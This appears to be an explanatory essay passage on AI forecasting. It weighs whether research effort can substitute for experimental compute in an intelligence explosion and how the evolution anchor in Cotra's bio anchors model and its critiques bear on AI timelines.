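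Gwern argues more generally that the theorems concern exact solutions in the worst case, and practical problems are rarely that demanding. People have solved the travelling salesman problem exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest, even though the number of possible routes has about 11 million digits. Most of the difficulty lies in removing the last fraction of a percent, and there is no sign that evolution had to find an optimal brain to produce human intelligence. Our brains are good enough for what our ancestors did with them, and nobody thinks they are optimal.

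Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, shows another way around the limit. Predicting the shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids may be intractable, but AlphaFold only needs to work on natural proteins, which had to fold reliably in living cells. A method for designing minds could likewise ignore nearly all possible designs.

These replies refute the claim that complexity theory rules out large savings, but they don't show how large the savings will be. A problem can be far easier than its worst case and still take 10^35 FLOP. Gwern himself says that establishing a real limit would take a much more detailed analysis that connects computation to performance on actual tasks.

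Reasoning certainly can't shorten a search if the only test is a yes or no and a wrong answer reveals nothing about the others. As with guessing a random password, every method then has to try about half of the possibilities on average. But evolution could not have succeeded at such a search either, unless Earth was extraordinarily lucky, because far too few creatures have ever lived to try every genome. Natural selection must have had many partial successes to build on, and engineers can look for them too.

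## Estimating how far research effort can replace experiments

Better methods can save computation, but discovering them takes both research effort and experiments. The supply of research effort may soon grow much faster than the supply of computing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that match expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. One leading developer's computers could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. If the computing available for experiments stayed the same, research effort would increase roughly a thousandfold with no increase in experiments. How much faster research would go depends on how easily research effort can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

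### The production function

A production function gives the output that a combination of inputs produces. The one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is the effective research effort, which is the output.
- K is the computation available for experiments.
- L is the amount of thinking, by people or machines.
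- γ (gamma) is the weight of computation, between 0 and 1, and thinking has the remaining weight.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the inputs replace each other easily, and below 1, each holds the other back.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and at σ = 0 the output is the smaller of the two inputs.

In a simple example, both inputs have equal weights and are measured in multiples of today's amounts, so K, L and F all start at 1. Thinking then rises to 1,000 while the other input stays at 1. With an elasticity of 2.58, ρ is 0.612, and 1,000^0.612 is about 69. The average of 1 and 69 is 35, and 35^(1/0.612) is about 330, so output rises about 330-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the same calculation shows that output roughly doubles.

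| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Thinking needed to make up for losing 90% of the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 32 | 10 times |
| 0.893 | 16 | 24 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | no amount is enough |
| 0 | 1 | no amount is enough |

If the elasticity of substitution between research effort and computation is below 1, extra effort can raise output only up to a limit when computation is fixed. At 0.5, with equal weights on the two inputs, even infinite effort only doubles output. Above 1 there is no limit, and the formula allows research without experiments. At 2.58, with the same weights, about three times today's effort would produce today's output with no computation. This is implausible for AI research, so an elasticity measured from ordinary changes in a laboratory's budget is a poor guide to what happens when computation is short by twelve orders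 of magnitude.

The formula also treats higher-quality thinking as equivalent to more thinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

A second equation turns research effort into progress:

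improvement in algorithms per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. λ (lambda) is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

If λ is 1 and ideas don't get harder to find, progress speeds up in proportion to research effort. At the 2.8-fold yearly gain that one study found for language models, closing the gap of 12.3 orders of magnitude takes 27 years. Doubling the pace shortens this to 14 years, and a 330-fold increase shortens it to a month. Ideas do get harder to find, so the one-month figure is surely wrong, but the comparison shows how much the estimate depends on σ.

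### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how AI companies divide their money between people and computers. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more computation per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to computation. The size of this shift reveals the elasticity:

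ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

H is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of computation. If pay doubles relative to the price of computation, a company with an elasticity of 2.58 uses six times as much computation per person. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much.

They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that AI had contributed no thinking before 2025. The equation above gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on the method, so thinking appeared to replace computation easily.

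They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The input is no longer the amount of computation but the number of such experiments it allows:

E = x × K/T

T is the computation the company uses to train its models that year, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

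### Why the same data give opposite answers

Computation became much cheaper relative to pay over this period, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. When a product gets cheaper and buyers respond by spending a larger share of their budget on it, they are using it to replace something else. But the largest models grew faster than computation got cheaper. If the price of computation falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. A company that still spends a growing share of its budget on experiments evidently can't replace them with people.

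The elasticity depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. The data don't show whether they do, because the companies don't publish how much computation they use for research. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computation at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

This assumption undermines the estimate of −0.10 in particular. If K is always a third of T, the number of large experiments never changes, and T is on both sides of the equation. Once the regression controls for T, only the number of staff is left to explain. The estimate therefore shows that, for a given amount of training, the number of staff hardly varied with relative pay, and it provides no separate information about how much computation went to research.

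The ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, though the two sources may not define research in the same way. An error that was the same every year would not affect the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both.

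The rest of the data is better but still rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. The years listed for the four companies add up to 25, not 27.

The higher estimate, 2.58, also varies with the method and data used. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks all gave similar results, but the estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computation differently. That is slightly below the dividing line at 1, and in the example above it means that a thousandfold increase in thinking gives a 16-fold gain instead of a 330-fold one. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.65. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

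### Whether researchers can avoid full-size experiments

Researchers with more time to think can choose experiments more carefully and design each one to answer more questions. They can also do most of their work on small models and use scaling laws to predict which design will do best at full size. Chan and colleagues note that further research might find better ways to extrapolate from small runs.

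However, small runs can mislead, as they did with OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, and some ideas, such as the transformer, help much more at large scale. Full-size tests also take time, since the longest training runs last three months or more. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that AI can't cause a runaway acceleration through software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must grow that much.

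Whitfill and Wu's formula suggests a way to combine these arguments. They treat x, the benefit of extrapolating from small runs, as fixed, but better theories of scaling would raise it, and finding such theories mostly takes thought. If x rises from 100 to 1,000, the same computers can run ten times as many useful experiments. This helps even if σ is zero and experiments limit the research. Thinking can therefore save a great deal of computation by making small experiments more informative, even if it can't replace experiments. Researchers would still need some large runs to check their extrapolations.

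*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that abundant machine thought would speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Evolving intelligence is formally computer science, but its tests are more like clinical trials because each candidate with a human-sized brain takes a lot of computation to test. No test that takes much less computation can replace these unless small brains turn out to predict how large ones behave.

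### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

When AI systems do the thinking, their discoveries can make them better researchers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the key question is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much thinking ability a system gains by working on better algorithms or bigger and faster brains. He introduced the idea with the example of a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, but its output doubled every two minutes.

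Yudkowsky described three cases:

- In a "fizzle", each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work, so self-improvement soon stalls.
- In a "combustion", k is about 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy.
- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and one system may improve itself very quickly.

Some of his evidence for the explosion came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence apparently didn't take exponentially more selection. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weak evidence about how far thinking can replace experiments, because every animal that lived was another trial, whereas an AI with a fixed supply of computing would have to do more thinking with the same number of trials.

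Whitfill and Wu's model covers the case where AI can do all the thinking but computation is fixed. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, it explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1, which means that past discoveries make further percentage gains easier. A φ above 1 is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the explosion without AI.

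Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Sustaining Moore's law has also taken more and more researchers. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems, not the people working on them, so giving the work to machines won't prevent it.

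This is a good argument against assuming that self-improvement must accelerate, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. Even if ideas get harder to find, the number of AI researchers can grow fast enough to more than compensate. Whether it does depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which Whitfill and Wu write as λ/(1 − φ). If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run, and progress accelerates.

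Tadepalli's table of published estimates puts r at 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and Daniel Eth put r between 1 and 4. If r is 1.89, doubling the research makes AI 3.7 times as efficient, but if r is 0.83, it makes AI only 1.8 times as efficient, which is less than the doubling needed. Most of these estimates are above 1, but they come from periods in which researchers also had more and more computing power. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from larger and more numerous experiments, in which case r would be lower with fixed computing power.

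Davidson also co-wrote a 2026 study of what happens when hardware can improve too. According to Chan and colleagues, the study found that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But better hardware increases the supply of computation, so this finding doesn't show that thought can make up for a fixed supply.

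Another of Thorstad's arguments depends heavily on the choice of scale. He cites a study in which exponential growth in computation led only to linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in tasks such as weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400-point increase multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in the rating means exponential growth in those odds. His argument is stronger for weather forecasts, where accuracy has a more direct meaning.

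### Two models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI is already close to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computation. They measured ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a single scale based on many benchmarks. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to better algorithms

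They calculated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. They used 6.5 for the response of ability to algorithms, so each extra point on the index takes roughly 15% better algorithms. An extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive to produce the next one. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the speedups that engineers report. By these estimates, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it needs to be, though they think it is growing.

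Another estimate cited in the paper reverses this conclusion. It covers every stage of development and puts algorithmic improvement at tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the feedback would already be strong enough. If research effort is growing sixfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to 25%. Sixfold growth is plausible, because OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

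Two of the researchers call their calibration "very loose" in a 2026 research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computation. The other models combine the two. Both have to improve fast enough, because a task that only humans can do slows the rest of the research. Similarly, Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up and the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast.

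In Tadepalli's model, this tenfold limit holds if research tasks can't replace each other at all. If AI does 90% of the work, humans can concentrate on the remaining tenth, which then gets ten times as much attention. But Tadepalli sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. This elasticity describes how one kind of research work replaces another, while Whitfill and Wu's describes how thinking replaces experiments.

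Tadepalli estimated how fast capability grows from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled human takes. He calculated that each time this length doubles, AI can do about 60% of the work previously left to humans. The counterpart of r came to 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of each input, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%.

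Tadepalli says that the 49% is not a probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the bottleneck that matters most here, the computing power needed for experiments, and counts only the computing power that the AI researchers themselves run on. If experiments are a serious constraint, an acceleration is less likely than his figure suggests.

### What the laboratories report

The most recent evidence comes from the companies themselves, and nobody outside them can fully check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet develop its own successor autonomously. According to Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues repeat, the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of its research and development that AI carried out with only high-level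 human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

According to Tadepalli, Anthropic built the second measure by dividing its work on models into 378 categories, weighting them by the staff time they took and rating how far AI had automated each one. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks are left to automate.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it implies only a modest speedup so far. If AI did all of this work and people moved to the other 74%, they could get through about 35% more work, assuming that research needs every task in fixed proportions. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 and unlimited AI labour, the gain would be at most a factor of 2.2. Both figures assume that people spend no time on supervision and never have to wait for experiments.

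Other figures look larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Self-reported productivity rose roughly fourfold in an Anthropic document on one of its models, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated their gain at 1.4-fold to twofold. Cunningham and colleagues find these numbers hard to interpret, though the trend is clearly upward.

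These figures show that thinking is becoming cheaper and more plentiful inside the companies, as it would at the start of a thousandfold increase in L, but none of them measures the elasticity. If σ is close to zero, AI could eventually do all the thinking and the number of experiments would still limit progress.

### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computation and measure their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu also hope to run randomised trials.

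One group of teams might get ten times the usual amount of thinking. With equal weights and λ = 1, their progress should be 4.6 times as fast if the elasticity is 2.58, 1.8 times as fast if it is 0.5, and no faster if it is zero. But progress would also be 1.8 times as fast if the elasticity is 1 and computation has a weight of three-quarters. A second group with ten times the computation would distinguish these two cases, since its progress would be 1.8 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.5 and 5.6 times as fast if it is 1. A third group should get ten times as much of both. If its progress is less than ten times as fast, the shortfall shows how much researchers lose by working in parallel.

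The experiment would also have to test whether teams' experiments have to grow with the models, the question that divided Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Some teams could try to improve a small model and others a much larger one, with the same computation for experiments. If the teams with the larger model make much slower progress, experiments do have to grow. The organisers would need to check every team's best ideas at full size, because otherwise a team could do well with ideas that help only small models.

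Using AI agents instead of extra human researchers would make this cheaper, and a company can run as many copies as it likes. But the result would then apply to the agents' thinking, and they may be worse than a good researcher at choosing experiments.

The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. A doubling is probably too small to be informative. With equal weights on researchers and computation, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 47% at an elasticity of 2.58 and by 33% at 0.5, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. Asking about a hundredfold increase would be more informative, although no manager has seen one.

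## Using the evolution estimate in a forecast

To get a date from an amount of computation, a forecaster has to work out when somebody could afford it. Cotra did this in her 2020 report for "transformative" AI, as she called systems with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Evolution was one of six comparisons with biology on which she based the computation required. The table lists them with the medians from Epoch AI's summary of her model and the weights from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander. (Epoch AI swaps the weights for short and long tasks.)

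| Comparison | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^32 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 15% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
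| Requirement higher than all of these | none | 10% |

The brain-sized networks differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. It takes at most 17 minutes for short tasks, at most 12 days for medium tasks, and up to 32 years for long tasks.

Cotra then assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, reducing the computation required, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars in 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's economy. Her model gave an 8% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

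### What the upper bound assumes

Ahuja and Schmidt describe the evolution estimate as a soft upper bound on the computation needed to build human-level AI. If engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did, they shouldn't need more computation than it used. By the time they have that much, someone will probably have built human-level AI, either by evolving it or by a method that needs less computation.

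The bound is too low if it leaves out an environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate, or if human-level intelligence evolved on Earth through luck that engineers would have to reproduce. It also assumes that computation is the main obstacle, since a developer with 10^41 FLOP can't do much with it without knowing what to run.

There is also some doubt about what Cotra meant. Her hypothesis, as Sempere quotes it in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, is that training will take about as much computation as evolution because our algorithms should be about as efficient as natural selection. Misha Yagudin told Sempere it was unclear whether this meant simulating evolution at all. If developers train a network directly, they may not need to simulate a planet. But then the bound loses its main advantage, because evolution's success doesn't show that another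 method would work with the same computation.

An upper bound on the computation needed gives an upper bound on the date only if the computation available eventually reaches it. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote the report, said on his blog, Cold Takes, that if Cotra's trends continue, even the most demanding requirements, including evolution's, will probably become affordable this century.

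We can check roughly what this takes. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so if the price fell by six orders of magnitude, a dollar would buy 10^23. If the US economy grows by 3% a year, 1% of it will be about 10^12 dollars in 2080, enough for 10^35 FLOP. Better algorithms would have to supply the other six orders of magnitude, which takes 60 years if efficiency doubles every three years. On these assumptions the date is about 2080, or later if algorithmic gains run out, a possibility Cotra allowed for. The claim depends heavily on whether an evolution-style search would improve as steadily as image recognition, where Cotra got her rate.

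### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this comparison is worthless because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Brains and AI programs also use computation differently, and Yudkowsky thought that knowing less about this difference didn't make comparing their computation any more useful. He objected to the evolution estimate for the same reason. Natural selection and researchers search for designs so differently, he argued, that we can't use the computation one needed to estimate what the other will need.

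His main example of a failed estimate was Moravec's, from 1988. As Yudkowsky tells it, Moravec calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached that power in 2008, but the AI didn't appear. In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, called this a misreading. Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, by 2038. If they are right, it is too early to call the prediction a failure.

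The essay is a dialogue. In a scene set around 2006, a character estimates that evolution performed 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky answers that he dismissed such figures at the time because the approach appealed to people who had no idea how to design a mind. He also found it suspicious that Cotra's median was 30 years away, since forecasters have often predicted AI in about 30 years, no matter when they were writing.

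Karnofsky replied that he would also take an estimate based on watts seriously if AI systems got steadily better as they used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought ability was related to computation in this way. He agreed that 10^43 was open to challenge as a median, but thought it was still relevant because people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

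Yudkowsky's objection is convincing against 10^41 as a best guess, since there is no reason to think researchers would need as much computing power as natural selection happened to use. It doesn't refute the upper bound, which assumes only that a copy of evolution would work. But an upper bound this high is compatible with almost any date, so even if Karnofsky is right about it, that gives Yudkowsky no reason to expect AI later.

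Yudkowsky also criticized how Cotra treated better algorithms. Her rate implied that software became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times the computation, which hardly anyone believes. Mark Xu, a commenter, replied that every algorithm stops improving at some level of computation, and that new algorithms mostly raise this level. Christiano's chess comparison fits this. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, but the methods of 1995 could hardly reach modern strength with any amount of computation.

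A saving is therefore meaningful only if the old method would have succeeded eventually. That is harder to establish for the programs of 2006 than for evolution, which we know produced human intelligence at least once.

### How far the evolution figure moves a forecast

The evolution figure makes little difference in Cotra's model. Even if it contributed nothing to the 47% probability for 2050, dropping it and spreading its 10% weight over the other possibilities would have raised that probability only to 47 ÷ 0.9, or 52%.

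In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn similarly cut the weight on evolution, from 10% to 3%, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He argued that training with gradients is much more efficient than evolutionary search, and that developers can skip large parts of evolution by building in human knowledge. By the same arithmetic, this change alone raises the probability for 2050 to only 51%. Hobbhahn's median was 2036, 16 years before Cotra's, so most of the difference must have come from his other changes. For example, he assumed faster algorithmic progress and thought that a transformative system would need less computation than a brain, while Cotra thought it would need ten times as much as a brain.

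The more a forecaster relies on the upper bound, the more they should revise their beliefs on learning that it leaves out the environment. Sempere suggested how large the revision might be. A forecaster who tracks probabilities in a spreadsheet and doesn't much care about evolution might change them by 0.1%. One who moves all of Cotra's weight on evolution to much later dates might change them by about 10%, and someone who relied mainly on this bound might change them by much more. The revision makes late dates more likely and slightly weakens the case that human-level AI will arrive this century.

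### Which inputs failed

In 2026, Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He also considered Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and gave a median of 2043. Both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, but they put algorithmic improvement at 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. According to Alexander, effective computation (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the forecast 3.6-fold. The difference is 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly three over six years. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

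Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She started from image recognition, where efficiency had doubled every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a broader problem with no simple benchmark to optimise. Alexander thinks even the image recognition rate was too pessimistic, because researchers had already made the easy gains there and had much more left to find in frontier AI.

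Nobody had built human-level AI when he wrote, so his verdict depends on other forecasts. He considers a date in the 2050s implausible largely because most forecasters now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is also less certain than his comparison suggests, with published estimates for language models ranging from about twofold to sixfold a year.

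Alexander gives the evolution figure as 10^45 in this post, although he correctly reported it as 10^41 in 2022. The error makes no difference to his conclusions. He says the model's dates would barely change if Cotra had kept only the brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours to days.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons were unrelated to evolution. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world soon afterwards, and that it might not need much training on long tasks. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

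### A combined calculation

The evolution figure is more useful for its original question, which is whether anyone could afford a search like evolution's. For this we need a range for each of the three quantities, in orders of magnitude of FLOP:

- The computation needed is 41 to 49. The low end covers nervous systems only, and the high end adds a detailed environment for every nematode.
- The savings are 2 to 13. At the low end, each test lasts 30 years and supplies as little information as tests did in small experiments. At the high end, each test lasts an hour and selection is perfectly efficient.
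- The supply is 28.7 today, from the largest AI data centre running for a year. In 2040 it is 30 to 34. The low end assumes today's budget, the slower price trend of 2006–2021 and chips running at a third of their top speed. The high end assumes ten trillion dollars and price-performance growing 66% a year. Ten times today's budget and growth of 49% a year would give 32.

Subtracting the supply from the requirement gives the saving at which the search becomes affordable.

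| Computation needed (FLOP) | Saving needed now | Saving needed in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^41 (nervous systems only) | 12.3 | 9 (7 to 11) |
| 10^45 (one hard step remains) | 16.3 | 13 (11 to 15) |
| 10^49 (detailed surroundings for every worm) | 20.3 | 17 (15 to 19) |

With today's hardware, only the first row is within the range of savings, and barely. By 2040 the first row looks much more achievable, while the second would still take an almost perfect search. After that, waiting helps less and less, because conventional chips have room for only about 3.3 more orders of magnitude in price-performance. Even with a budget of ten trillion dollars, the supply levels off at about 34.3, so engineers would always need a saving of nearly seven orders of magnitude unless they had a different kind of computer.

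We can find which input matters most by setting every input to the middle of its range and then changing one at a time. With all of them at their middle values, the shortfall in 2040 is 45 − 7.5 − 32 = 5.5 orders of magnitude.

| Quantity changed | Range | Shortfall in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 2 to 13 | 11 to 0 |
| Computation needed | 41 to 49 | 1.5 to 9.5 |
| Supply | 30 to 34 | 7.5 to 3.5 |

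The savings matter most, and only they can close the gap alone. If the three errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of 5.5² + 4² + 2², or about 7 orders of magnitude either way. The shortfall in 2040 could be more than 12 orders of magnitude, or there could already be more than enough computing power for the search. The savings account for about 60% of this uncertainty (measured as variance) and the supply for only 8%, so a better forecast of chip prices would hardly reduce it. It would help much more to know how short a reliable test of intelligence can be, and how much information a search gets from each test when the problem is hard.

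Astral Codex Ten describes forecasts with dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. These are compatible with a large shortfall in the computing power needed to evolve AI, because the forecasters mostly expect developers to keep improving today's methods. They can extrapolate from the progress of existing systems, for instance from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar point in 2023, saying that biological comparisons had become less informative now that there were trends in AI itself to extend. An error of several orders of magnitude in the evolution estimate would hardly change the forecasts that Astral Codex Ten describes.

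### Common errors

Several mistakes can move a forecast by decades:

- Mixing FLOP with FLOP/s. Reading Shulman and Bostrom's speed as a total, an error of 7.5 orders of magnitude, is worth about 44 years of price-performance growth at 49% a year. A related mistake is to assume that a computer fast enough to run a brain is also fast enough to train one. The supercomputer that Alexander uses as an example can perform 10^17 FLOP/s, ten times what Cotra thought a human-level system would need to run, but it would take 300,000 years to perform 10^30 FLOP of training.
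- Reading an upper bound as a best guess. With 10^41 FLOP as the central requirement, the rough calculation with Cotra's trends gives a date around 2080, while her median, with only 10% of the weight on evolution, was 2052.
- Counting the same saving twice. Hobbhahn gave evolution less weight because gradients are more efficient than blind search. A forecaster who adopts his weight and also subtracts the gradient's advantage from 10^41 has used one fact to make two corrections.
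- Extending a spending trend indefinitely. The largest data centre is worth about $46 billion, and 1% of the US economy is roughly $300 billion. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs has, it would reach Cotra's limit in about a year and a half. From then on it could grow only as fast as the economy, and at 3% a year a tenfold increase takes 78 years.
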